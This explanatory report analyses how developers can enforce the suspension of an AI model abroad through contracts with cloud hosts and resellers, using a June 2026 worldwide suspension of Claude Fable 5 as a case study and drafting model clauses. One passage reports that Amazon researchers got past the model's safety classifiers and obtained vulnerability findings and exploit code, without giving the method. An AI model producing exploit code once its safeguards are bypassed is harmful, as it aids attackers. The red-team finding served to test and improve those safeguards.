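# Enforcing the suspension of an AI model across borders through contracts and cloud terms

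## How models reach users abroad, and what a suspension is

A large AI model is a very big file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model. Most users never have a copy. They send text over the internet to a company that runs the model and get text back. That company may be the developer, a cloud host such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or a business in another country that obtained the weights under a contract. So when a government or a developer stops a model in one country, the model may well keep running in another. If no statute there requires the company running it to stop, the developer has to rely on what that company promised in its contract and on whatever technical control the developer has kept. How much a developer can achieve by these means is disputed, and depends largely on how the model reached the user.

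### Suspension, withdrawal and recognition

A suspension temporarily stops access to a model. A withdrawal, such as removing a model from a cloud host's catalogue, ends access with no plan to restore it.

Commercial contracts draw roughly this line. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers other companies' models through a service called Bedrock and publishes the terms for them in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. These include the terms of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. If Anthropic suspends a customer's access, it promises to make reasonable efforts to restore it once the cause is cured, "where curable". If either side terminates the contract, the customer loses access with no promise that anyone will try to restore it. A suspension whose cause can't be cured can therefore become a withdrawal without anyone making a further decision.

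Recognition means acting on another country's suspension when no local law requires it. If an American agency ordered a developer to stop offering a model, and a host in Singapore then took the model offline for its own customers even though Singaporean law did not require it, the host would be recognising the American suspension. Lawyers often use the word more narrowly, to mean a court's acceptance of a foreign judgment, but recognition in the wider sense does not need a court.

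It also matters who decided on the suspension, because a contract usually allows one only after certain events, known as triggers. A government or court may order it, the developer may choose it for safety reasons, or the host may impose it whatever the developer thinks. Anthropic's Bedrock terms have a trigger that roughly matches each case. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from providing the service, if it sees "a risk to or attack on any of the Services", or if a vendor cuts off something Anthropic needs to provide access. The match is loosest for the developer's safety decision. If a developer finds its model giving real help to weapons makers, the service is endangering other people, and it is not obvious that this counts as a risk to the service itself.

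Hosts can also suspend access themselves, but only on their own platforms. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to any model, or to Bedrock as a whole, while following up suspected abuse. AWS cannot, however, stop the same model on Google's cloud.

A suspension can have more than one of these origins. If a government orders a developer to stop, and the developer passes the order on to a host in a third country, the host receives a request from a business partner that cites a foreign order. The host may have obligations to the developer under their contract but none to the foreign government.

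### Five supply routes

How a suspension can be enforced on any given route to users abroad depends mostly on who holds the weights, who sells to the customer, and who can switch the model off. These can be different companies.

| Supply route | Who holds the weights | Who sells to the customer | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer, on its own or rented machines | The developer, sometimes with a cloud company handling the bill | The developer |
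| Cloud-hosted, sold by the developer | The cloud host has the running copy | The developer | The cloud host, at the developer's request or on its own decision |
| Cloud-hosted, sold by the cloud | The cloud host has the running copy | The cloud host | The cloud host |
| Weights delivered to a separate operator | The operator | The developer or the operator, depending on the deal | The operator; the developer only if it built in a remote control |
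| Open weights | Everyone who has downloaded them | Often nobody | Each holder, for its own copy |

The developer's own service is mostly the simple case, though another company may sell it. A customer of Claude Platform on AWS signs up in Amazon's console, logs in with Amazon credentials and gets a bill from Amazon. Yet Anthropic operates the service, as Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains, and sets the rate limits. The arrangement in Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of models, is similar. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the Claude models there even where they run on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure, and they retire on Anthropic's schedule.

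Nor does it matter much who owns the machines. When Anthropic launched the AWS version, it wrote in Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* that processing took place outside Amazon's boundary. For workspaces created since 18 September 2026, Anthropic runs the models on Amazon's infrastructure. Anthropic was the operator before the change and is the operator after it. (Amazon checks the customer's credentials on this service, so it could presumably lock customers out as well. But Anthropic does not need Amazon's help to stop the model.)

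On Bedrock, by contrast, AWS describes Anthropic's models as "sold by Anthropic", and Cohere, AI21 Labs, Luma AI and Stability AI also sell their own. These developers do not control the running copies of their models. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers a model to AWS, and Bedrock then makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. There is one such account per developer in each region, and the developers have no access to any of them. AWS presents this as a privacy measure that keeps customers' prompts from developers, but on the same description, developers also cannot shut off the running copies themselves.

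Under the terms of Cohere, a Canadian developer, the company "may require that" the marketplace suspend a customer's access if the customer breaks the rules or fails to pay. Anthropic's Bedrock terms read as though Anthropic would suspend access itself, although AWS runs the system. Anthropic's undated *Service Specific Terms* describes Bedrock as "hosted and managed" by AWS, and Vertex AI, Google's equivalent, as hosted and managed by Google. Google Cloud now has two Claude offerings, and Google operates the one labelled "Google managed", according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

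A model can reach users by both routes at once, even within a single cloud. When AWS (2026) announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it offered customers a choice between Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic could stop the model on its own on Claude Platform on AWS, but on Bedrock it needed AWS to act. This difference is relevant to the worldwide suspension of Fable 5 later that month, discussed below.

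Cloud companies also sell some models in their own name. On Bedrock, AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, Moonshot AI's Kimi, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's gpt-oss, among others. The developer appears only in some "additional terms", which for most of these models are just a link to the developer's public licence. Clouds sell closed models this way too. AWS sells the models of the French developer Mistral under terms that deny customers access to the weights without Mistral's consent, but give Mistral no right to suspend anybody. The range that Microsoft hosts and bills directly includes models from OpenAI, as well as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

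A developer can also hand the weights to a separate operator, which runs them on machines it controls. There is little public documentation of such deals. Poolside, which supplies AI models to businesses, describes deployments that serve models from "local GPU workloads", meaning specialised chips within the deployment. The big clouds offer something similar. With Microsoft's managed compute option, for example, a customer places a model's weights on dedicated virtual machines and pays for the machines by the hour. Once the weights are on an operator's machines, the developer can stop the model remotely only if it arranged for that beforehand, for instance with software that needs a new licence key every month.

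The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, and anyone may download them. Many of the licence links on AWS's page lead to Hugging Face, a website where developers publish weights, and Microsoft lets customers download open models from its catalogue. If AWS removed Qwen from Bedrock, Bedrock's customers would lose a convenient way to use it, but every copy already downloaded would still run, whatever the licence required of the person holding it.

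### A power to cut off and a duty to stop

A suspension can rest on a power to cut off or a duty to stop. A developer has a power to cut off if it has both the contractual right and the technical means to end access itself. A customer or host has a duty to stop if it has promised by contract to stop running or offering a model when told to.

A developer can use a power to cut off access without the other side's cooperation. If Anthropic suspends a customer in Brazil on its own platform, its servers stop responding to that customer's requests. A customer who thinks the suspension is unlawful or a breach of contract has to go to court to restore access, and Anthropic's terms make that lawsuit unattractive because they exclude liability for the consequences of a suspension. A duty to stop, by contrast, depends on the host's compliance. If the host refuses, it can leave the model running, and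 the developer has to sue, possibly in the host's own country.

A duty to stop therefore matters only where the other side could keep running the model. Many clauses that look like strong promises do not meet this condition. A Bedrock customer, for example, has no copy of the model and cannot use it once AWS closes access, so a promise to stop adds very little. Cohere's customers on Bedrock still agree to "immediately discontinue use" of its models when the contract ends, and Luma, which makes video models, obliges its customers to follow an instruction to stop using a service that is likely to attract an infringement claim.

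AWS's promise is the one that would count, but AWS is not a party to these customer agreements. For example, the customer accepts that Cohere may "require" a suspension, but whether AWS must comply depends on a separate agreement between Cohere and AWS. AWS's page contains the developers' terms with customers, not AWS's own supply agreements with developers.

There are some signs that the supply agreements between developers and hosts impose real obligations. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers require Amazon to have people review customers' prompts and outputs as a condition of access to their models. Stability AI disclaims liability to everyone "other than AWS" for discontinuing its service, so it may owe Amazon something if it pulls a model. Neither detail shows whether a host has promised to stop offering a model when a foreign government forces the developer to suspend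 it.

### Some legal vocabulary

Whether a duty to stop is worth anything depends on some general rules of law, which have technical names.

Privity is the rule that generally only the parties to a contract are bound by it or can enforce it. Developers selling through a cloud partly avoid this limit by contracting with the customer directly. Under AWS's *Request access to models*, a customer accepts the licence for a third-party model by first using that model. Cohere treats a breach by its customer's own customers as a breach by the direct customer, which makes the direct customer answerable but gives Cohere no contract with whoever committed the breach. To reach further down the chain, a developer needs a flow-down clause, which obliges a party to impose the same obligation on its own customers or suppliers. Contracts can also grant rights to an outsider. Luma's terms give AWS such rights,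 but only under the indemnity clause, in which the customer promises to cover the cost of certain claims.

A contract's governing law is the national or state law used to interpret it. The parties usually choose it, and the developer usually writes the clause. Under AWS's published copy of Anthropic's terms, a German customer contracts with an Irish company under Irish law, and a Japanese customer contracts with the American parent company under Californian law. Cohere applies the law of Ontario to everyone outside the United States. However, every legal system has some overriding mandatory rules, which its courts apply whatever law the parties chose. Some countries also have blocking statutes, which forbid or penalise compliance with specified foreign measures.

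A separate clause determines who decides disputes. Cohere sends its non-American customers to the courts of Toronto. Anthropic uses arbitration, in which a private decision-maker rules instead of a judge. It takes place in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and in San Francisco for everybody else. An arbitrator cannot enforce an award, so if the loser does not comply, the winner has to take the award to a court with authority over the loser, and that court may be in another country.

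The winner of a dispute may get damages, which are money paid to make up for a loss, and may also get an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. A party that defies a court's injunction risks fines or worse. A developer that wants a model switched off will care far more about the injunction. Damages may be small anyway. Apart from indemnities, Anthropic's Bedrock terms, for example, exclude lost profits and cap what either side can owe at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The same terms leave both sides free to seek "equitable relief", which includes injunctions. Cohere expressly keeps the right to seek an injunction in any appropriate jurisdiction, but only over violations of its intellectual property or of confidentiality.

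## The worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer worldwide, after the American government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them. Cloud hosts and resellers also stopped offering the models, both in the United States and in other countries, and in several known cases they did so within hours. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. The episode tested whether a suspension ordered in one country can be enforced in others, although it was an easier test than it appears.

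### From the release to the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strict classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

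Fable 5 reached customers through several companies at once. It was available through Anthropic's own service, Bedrock and Microsoft's Foundry. *Claude Fable 5* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced the model for Google Cloud, and Microsoft-owned GitHub began adding it to its coding assistant, Copilot (GitHub, 2026).

According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government several times that the release was coming, and officials had not objected. Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. In response to their prompts, the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June and the following morning.

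Axios reports that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. If Anthropic had agreed, the suspension would have been its own decision, and it would have had to justify the suspension to customers on a different contractual ground. Anthropic instead received a formal directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time.

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) the same day. The company wrote that it disagreed with the order but would comply, and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the bypass, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it argued that other public models could find them without a bypass.

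Most of what is known about the order comes from Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. But the government had still released no statement confirming the directive when Gartner, a research firm, assessed the episode. This matters for working out which companies the order legally bound.

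### An order about nationality

The directive required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, but did not require it to stop serving Americans. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* also says that the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

Anthropic shut everyone out because, it explained, the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An online service may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these establishes nationality. Location wasn't enough because the order covered a French engineer working in Chicago but not an American on holiday in Paris. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, adds that many customers share the same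 cloud service, which made selective enforcement impractical.

The rule covered people inside the United States because American export law can treat giving a foreign national there access to controlled technology as an export, known as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm also warns that a business that had built Fable 5 into an internal tool could make a deemed export itself if a foreign employee used the tool, even indirectly.

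The American government ordered only part of the worldwide suspension. Its order required Anthropic, at least under American law, to stop serving foreign customers, and Anthropic chose to suspend service to Americans as well. An American customer might therefore have had a better argument than a foreign one that no law prevented Anthropic from serving it, depending on how a court read the suspension clause.

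### What the hosts did

Bedrock is the most informative case because Anthropic needed AWS to act there, and AWS did. IsDown, a website that collects companies' status updates, reproduces AWS's notice in *Outage in Amazon AI* (2026). AWS wrote that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models "for all users in all regions", to support compliance with the directive. It told customers they could keep using Anthropic's other models and referred them to Anthropic's statement.

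AWS seems to have taken about four hours to act. Its notice is timed 1:26 a.m. on 13 June, with no time zone. If that is Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), it was 9:26 p.m. on 12 June in Washington. Two other records fit this reading. Reuters' one-line news brief, *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*, is dated 12 June. *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026), from the reseller APIYI, cites AWS's pause and bears a time equivalent to 10:25 p.m. in Washington, about an hour after AWS's notice.

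The shutdown also seems to have reached machines in Europe. On 10 June, Bedrock listed Fable 5 as active in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, according to *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a test by Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Claude. If AWS did what it announced, it stopped the model in Sweden because of an American order. Unless Swedish or European law also required this, AWS was recognising a foreign suspension there. But AWS is an American company, so it had plenty of reason to take the order seriously wherever its machines were.

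AWS said that Anthropic had requested the shutdown, and did not claim that the directive applied to AWS directly. AWS may have had a contractual duty to stop, but it could equally have acted as a favour to a business partner or out of legal caution. Without the supply agreement between the two companies, there is no way to tell whether AWS could have refused.

Google left much less public evidence of the suspension. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June and the arrival of another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 30 June, but have no entry about a suspension in between. Google had also not added a note to its launch announcement by July. The evidence that the model was turned off on Google Cloud comes from Anthropic, which wrote on 30 June that it would "re-enable access" there. The model had presumably been off since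 about 12 June, but the hour is unknown, as is whether Google or Anthropic turned it off.

The suspension affected two Microsoft products. Microsoft confirms that Anthropic runs the models in Foundry, so Anthropic could end access there without asking Microsoft. Foundry therefore provides little evidence of whether Microsoft would obey a request to suspend a model. In August, Microsoft's launch post for Fable 5 in Foundry still did not mention the suspension. The two companies' wider business was unaffected. On 29 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended, Microsoft moved Claude in Foundry from preview to general availability, as Virtualization Review (2026) reported.

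GitHub is a better example of a downstream deployer reacting. On 12 June it added an editor's note to its launch announcement, suspending Fable 5 in all versions of Copilot from that day and citing Anthropic's announcement as the reason. GitHub could hardly have kept offering the model without Anthropic's cooperation, because Anthropic's safety classifiers for Fable 5 depended on Anthropic keeping Copilot users' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days.

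### How resellers lost the model

Many developers reach Claude through an AI gateway, a service that offers one connection to models from many companies. A gateway passes requests to Anthropic or a cloud host and returns the answers, without holding a copy of the model's weights.

Customers of Netlify, which hosts websites and runs one of these gateways, lost access to Fable 5 without Netlify having to do anything. On 13 June, about eleven hours after the directive, Netlify told customers that requests to the model were failing because Anthropic had suspended access (notice preserved in Pingoru's *AI Gateway*, 2026). Netlify marked the incident as resolved two days later, when the model was still unavailable, so "resolved" can only have meant that Netlify had nothing left to fix.

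Other resellers wrote as though they had made a decision. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* presented the stop as compliance with the government's directive and said Vercel did not know whether the model would ever return. APIYI, which dates its notices in the time zone of China and Singapore, paused supply "in sync" with Anthropic and AWS and promised to resume when they did. These companies might have complied with a request even if they could have refused, but their notices are weak evidence of that, because customers of a reseller that ignored the suspension would only have received error messages.

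Having two suppliers did not help either. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* shows that the reseller disabled both of its routes to the model, one directly from Anthropic and one through Bedrock. Buying a model from two suppliers protects a business against a technical failure at one of them, but not against a decision by the developer that supplies both.

LLM Gateway also gave its customers a different explanation. It wrote that it was working through a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic, and did not mention the government or export controls. The notice is undated, so it might concern a separate problem. If it concerns the June suspension, a customer who relied on it would not have known that a foreign government was involved, and could not have judged whether their own contract allowed the interruption.

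Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether any vendor was still sending their requests to the suspended models through a managed service or a secondary platform. The advice was sensible for companies worried about their own liability, but such a vendor would have needed a working copy of Fable 5, and no independent operator is known to have had one.

### Why the hosts had little reason to refuse

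The case shows that a request from one company to another can work fast enough for an emergency. On a Friday evening, Anthropic got a model taken off another company's machines, apparently on two continents, in roughly four hours. The case is much weaker evidence of what happens when a host would rather not comply, because no host is known to have refused.

Anthropic thought the order was wrong, but once it had decided to comply, it wanted every host to stop running the model, as the government did. No host therefore had to choose between its supplier and the law. If Anthropic had instead fought the order in court and told AWS to keep the model running in Stockholm, AWS would have faced that hard choice, and its response would have revealed much more about what motivates cloud hosts.

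The three cloud hosts, AWS, Google and Microsoft, were also American companies. It is unclear whether the letter to Anthropic legally bound them, since the government had not published it. But any of them that kept serving the models to foreigners after the Commerce Department had told Anthropic to stop would have risked receiving a similar letter. Fear of export-control penalties could explain everything the three companies did, even if their contracts with Anthropic had not covered suspension.

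Amazon was especially unlikely to insist on keeping Fable 5 online, because its researchers had found the bypass and the company had called officials about it before the order. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

Hosts also had little to lose by suspending the model. Fable 5 had been live for only three days, which Gartner said limited the immediate impact. Few businesses could have come to depend on it in that time, although Anthropic complained that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that several of the notices directed customers to, was still available, and Anthropic called the situation a misunderstanding that it hoped to clear up soon. A host would face far more pressure to keep a model running if its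 customers had relied on it for a year, with no comparable substitute and no expected end date for the suspension.

A suspension would be hardest to enforce by contract against a host outside the United States that had its own copy of the weights, few American interests, and customers who wanted the model to stay up. The notices from the clouds and resellers don't describe any company in that position. AWS could have kept the model running on Bedrock, and Google may have been able to do the same on its own cloud, but both had strong legal reasons not to. Microsoft had the same reasons, and Foundry and Copilot also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Some of the resellers may have been beyond the reach of American law, but they had no copy of the model to run.

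### How the models came back

On 26 June the US government gave its first approval, allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of American organisations, roughly 100 according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). The government could approve these organisations by name, which avoided having to check the nationality of millions of users. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, lifted the export controls on both models in a letter to Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders.

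Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. By Anthropic's dates, it had been off for nineteen days. Other accounts round this to two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) or about three (Classmethod).

Zheng (2026) told Vercel's customers in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* that the model's safeguards had changed but the underlying model had not. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic still maintained that the original finding was minor, and reported that every other model it had tested, including the much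 smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

A change like this would be harder to make if an independent operator held the weights. Anthropic could install the new classifier on its own service and arrange for the cloud providers to do the same. An independent operator that had ignored the suspension would have kept running the model with the old safeguards, and Anthropic would have needed that operator's cooperation to replace them.

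Cloud hosts restored access at different times. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it promised a date only for its own services and wrote that it would restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible". Bedrock, the AWS service, was partly working within hours. Classmethod tested it at 3:50 p.m. Japanese time on 1 July (2:50 a.m. in Washington) and found the model listed as active in five regions, three in the United States plus Ireland and Tokyo. A request that Bedrock routed within the United States succeeded. Requests over the worldwide route failed from both Virginia and Tokyo, although the Tokyo error concerned a data-retention setting and may have been unrelated to the suspension.

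GitHub announced that Fable 5 was back in Copilot on 1 July, in a post that traeai (2026) reproduces. Vercel restored it the same day, as did Netlify (*Claude Fable 5 reactivated in AI Gateway*, 2026). Google and Microsoft do not seem to have announced restoration dates for Google Cloud and Foundry. Google evidently kept working with Anthropic, since by 9 November Google Cloud was offering a successor, Claude Fable 5.2.

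Anthropic may have offered partial refunds to Pro, Max and Team subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, provided they cancelled by 20 June. This comes from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which was relaying a report in Forbes, so it should be treated with caution. If it is right, Anthropic dealt with its simplest complaints at little cost. These came from people who had paid for the model and had it for three days at most. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 would have had larger and more complicated losses, and what they could recover would depend on their contracts.

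Mythos 5 was slower to return. The government lifted its export controls on 30 June, but Anthropic wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to other Glasswing partners, including those in other countries. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored, but did not specify who could use Mythos 5. Info-Tech Research Group still described the model that week as limited to the approved American organisations. If that was correct, foreign partners were still waiting on an arrangement between Anthropic and the American government after the export order had been lifted.

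## The view that contracts can do the work

A developer that wants to be able to stop its model abroad can wait for legislation there, or get the companies that run and resell the model to promise in advance to stop when told. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that developers use contracts to get customers to accept shutdowns and lesser restrictions beforehand, and to require any partner that holds a model's weights to comply when the developer restricts the model. Whether any host has made such a promise is not public. But developers already use contracts to apply other rules in many countries at once, so doing the same for suspensions is not far-fetched.

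### What a developer gains by using contracts

Contracts are quick to change. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, new terms take effect 30 days after the company posts them, or immediately if they are a response to a change in the law. Legislation takes far longer, and each country has to pass its own. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers legislation the cleanest and most durable way to let AI companies cooperate on safety, but sees gridlock in the US Congress as a real barrier.

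One set of terms also covers customers in many countries. Anthropic's Irish and American companies, for example, apply the same rules on use and suspension to their customers.

The developer's strongest leverage is probably its control over the next model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 around the start of September and Fable 5.2 by early November. A host that kept running Fable 5 against Anthropic's wishes would have had an outdated model within three months, and Anthropic could have credibly threatened, without going to court, to withhold the newer ones.

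The threat of withholding future models only works on a host that expects to get them. If a government indefinitely bars a developer from supplying a country, a host there has already lost those models and loses nothing more by keeping the old one running. The threat also won't deter a host that can buy an equally good model from someone else.

Anthropic can impose new terms on ordinary customers within a month, but it probably can't change its supply agreements with hosts as quickly. A duty to stop matters most in those agreements, and a company the size of Amazon presumably negotiates them instead of accepting the terms on Anthropic's website.

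### Terms that already apply across borders

Anthropic's customers may use Claude only in the countries and regions that the company supports, and Anthropic may suspend anyone who breaks this rule. Anthropic (2024) also included the rule in the terms for Claude on Google's Vertex AI in March 2024.

Under a rule based on location, a Chinese company could buy access through a subsidiary in another country, a gap Anthropic closed on 4 September 2025. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled through ownership from unsupported regions such as China, "regardless of where they operate", including any entity more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) confirms that the ban extends to overseas operations.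 According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*, the ban also affects customers who reach Claude through other companies' clouds. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among the firms it might affect.

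Anthropic presented the ownership rule as its own security decision. It was calling for strong export controls at the time, but it did not wait for a government to adopt them. The rule is therefore a good precedent for a developer setting one policy worldwide, but weaker evidence that such a policy works. Anthropic admitted that companies from restricted regions had continued to get access despite the earlier terms, and gave no figures in its announcement for how many it had cut off.

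The closest existing template for a suspension clause is Anthropic's category of "Covered Models". Anthropic applies this label to Claude models whose capabilities, in cybersecurity for instance, are a substantial step up from earlier models and create a higher risk of misuse. It designated the first two, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. By late November there were six, the latest of which were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

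Anthropic's *Covered Models* says, "These policies follow the model." Bedrock, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Foundry and Anthropic's own service must all keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and automated systems check them for harmful content. Anthropic also limits the Mythos models to approved partners. AWS (2026) told its customers that the extra conditions apply to these models "wherever they're offered", and repeated this for GovCloud, its separate cloud for regulated American customers. So at least one large host has publicly accepted that a developer's policy applies on the host's machines.

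Customers were less accepting. In June, Anthropic offered no exemption from the 30-day rule, even to businesses that had arranged for it to store none of their data. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that customers pushed back. By 1 September, Anthropic had announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, built with AWS, which will let eligible customers keep the monitoring data in a cloud environment they control. Until that system is ready, some customers can again have Anthropic store none of their data, although Anthropic may withdraw this option.

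Anthropic's uniform worldwide condition lasted about twelve weeks before the company announced a way around it, and that dispute was only about data storage. Customers would probably fight harder over a promise to switch off a product they had come to depend on. Anthropic seems to have designated each model at launch, before anyone had built on it, which may have helped. A developer would be wise to include a duty to stop in its terms from launch.

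### Earlier proposals

O'Brien and colleagues took their approach from cybersecurity, where companies plan their response to an attack before it happens. They grouped their "deployment corrections" into five kinds: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, removing capabilities, banning certain uses and shutting the model down. Their "deployment correction clause" would protect the developer when it took one of these steps, so it would support a power to cut off. The separate requirement that partners with the weights comply is a duty to stop, but O'Brien and colleagues drafted no wording for it. They also excluded open-weight models, for which they thought restrictions were largely unenforceable. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), placed the same measures within a wider security framework and stressed that they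 need continuous monitoring and thresholds set in advance.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) aimed instead to get competing developers to stop together. Felstead summarises the scheme in five steps. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and similar models. Other developers hear about the failure and also pause the development and deployment of similar models. The developers then investigate, add precautions, and resume only once the models meet certain safety thresholds.

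Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to get AI developers to pause together: public pressure, a contract among the developers, separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor, and legislation. Either type of contract would go further than a clause between a developer and its host, because a failure in one company's model would oblige its competitors to pause theirs.

The idea returned in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of the most capable models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes his first step as giving outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing access to a developer's systems, similar to an employee's. His proposal doesn't cover switching off models already in use abroad, but evaluators with that access could help with suspensions by checking whether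 a developer's stated reason was genuine.

### A clause built for suspensions

A usable clause has to settle in advance most of the questions a host might otherwise argue about when asked to suspend the model. The wording marked as illustration below is invented and assumes an agreement between a developer and a host that runs its own copy of the model.

The contract should first list the events that trigger a suspension. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of clear evidence that someone is using a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. A foreign order to suspend the model should be listed as a separate trigger, because otherwise the host could reply that the order does not bind it. The list should leave out commercial reasons. Anthropic's standard customer terms allow a suspension if a legal change would materially raise the cost of the service, and a host would be foolish to accept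 a duty to stop for that reason.

> *Illustration:* "Suspension Event" means (a) any government or court order that requires the Developer to stop providing the Model to any person, whether or not the order binds the Host; (b) credible evidence that the Model is giving material help towards mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks; or (c) the theft of the Model's weights. A commercial dispute is not a Suspension Event.

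Someone then has to certify that a trigger has occurred. The developer can do this quickly alone, but the host has to take its word. Requiring an outside body to agree first gives the host more protection but may leave the model running for days. O'Brien and colleagues did not say how to divide the authority, though they pointed to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. In one of their hypothetical cases, the head of the security team shuts down a model at about five in the morning while the chief executive is asleep. The clause should therefore name a role that someone always fills, and leave the outside check until after the suspension.

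> *Illustration:* The Developer's security officer on duty may certify a Suspension Event. The suspension ends after seven days unless the Independent Evaluator confirms that the order exists or that the evidence supports the certificate.

The deadline should be in hours. AWS seems to have needed about four hours in June, so a four-hour deadline is realistic for at least one large host, even on a Friday evening. Four hours may still be too long for some emergencies. O'Brien and colleagues note that a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour in 2012. They suggest automatic restrictions where people would react too slowly, and a contract could require the host to install them.

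> *Illustration:* The Host shall stop all use of the Model within four hours of receiving the certificate. The Host shall keep staff available at all times to receive it.

Some customers, such as an emergency service that has built the model into its systems, may need longer. Developers could let a short list of approved users keep access. In another of the hypothetical cases, however, the developer rejects such a list because attackers could break into the approved accounts.

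The clause's territorial scope has to be broader than that of the order behind the suspension. The American directive in June covered only foreign nationals, so if a clause had copied its terms, a host could have insisted on continuing to serve Americans. The clause also needs an exception for local law, since a host is unlikely to sign a promise that might force it to break that law.

> *Illustration:* The duty applies to every copy that the Host or its affiliates run, in any country. If an order covers only some users and the parties cannot reliably separate them from the rest, the duty applies to all users. This clause does not require the Host to break the law of the place where it runs the Model.

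Shutdown is hard to verify on a service like Bedrock, where the developer cannot look inside the accounts that hold its model. The host could send a signed list of every location where the model had been running and the time it stopped in each. The developer could then send test requests through ordinary customer accounts in each region, as Classmethod did when Fable 5 returned in July. These requests would reveal a public service that was still running, but the developer would need an audit or access to the host's logs to find a private copy that the host had kept for its own staff.

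> *Illustration:* Within one hour of the shutdown, the Host shall send the Developer a signed list of all copies of the Model, with the time it disabled each. The Developer may appoint an auditor to check the list.

The host's promise is worth less if its resellers have promised nothing. A flow-down clause would require the host to bind its resellers to the same duty, and developers have some leverage to insist on one. Anthropic's terms, for example, forbid customers to resell its services without approval, so Anthropic could approve only resellers that accept the duty and pass it on. The clause should also set the resellers' deadline, because separate deadlines can add up. If each company in a chain of three had four hours to act after being notified, the last might not act until twelve hours after the first was notified.

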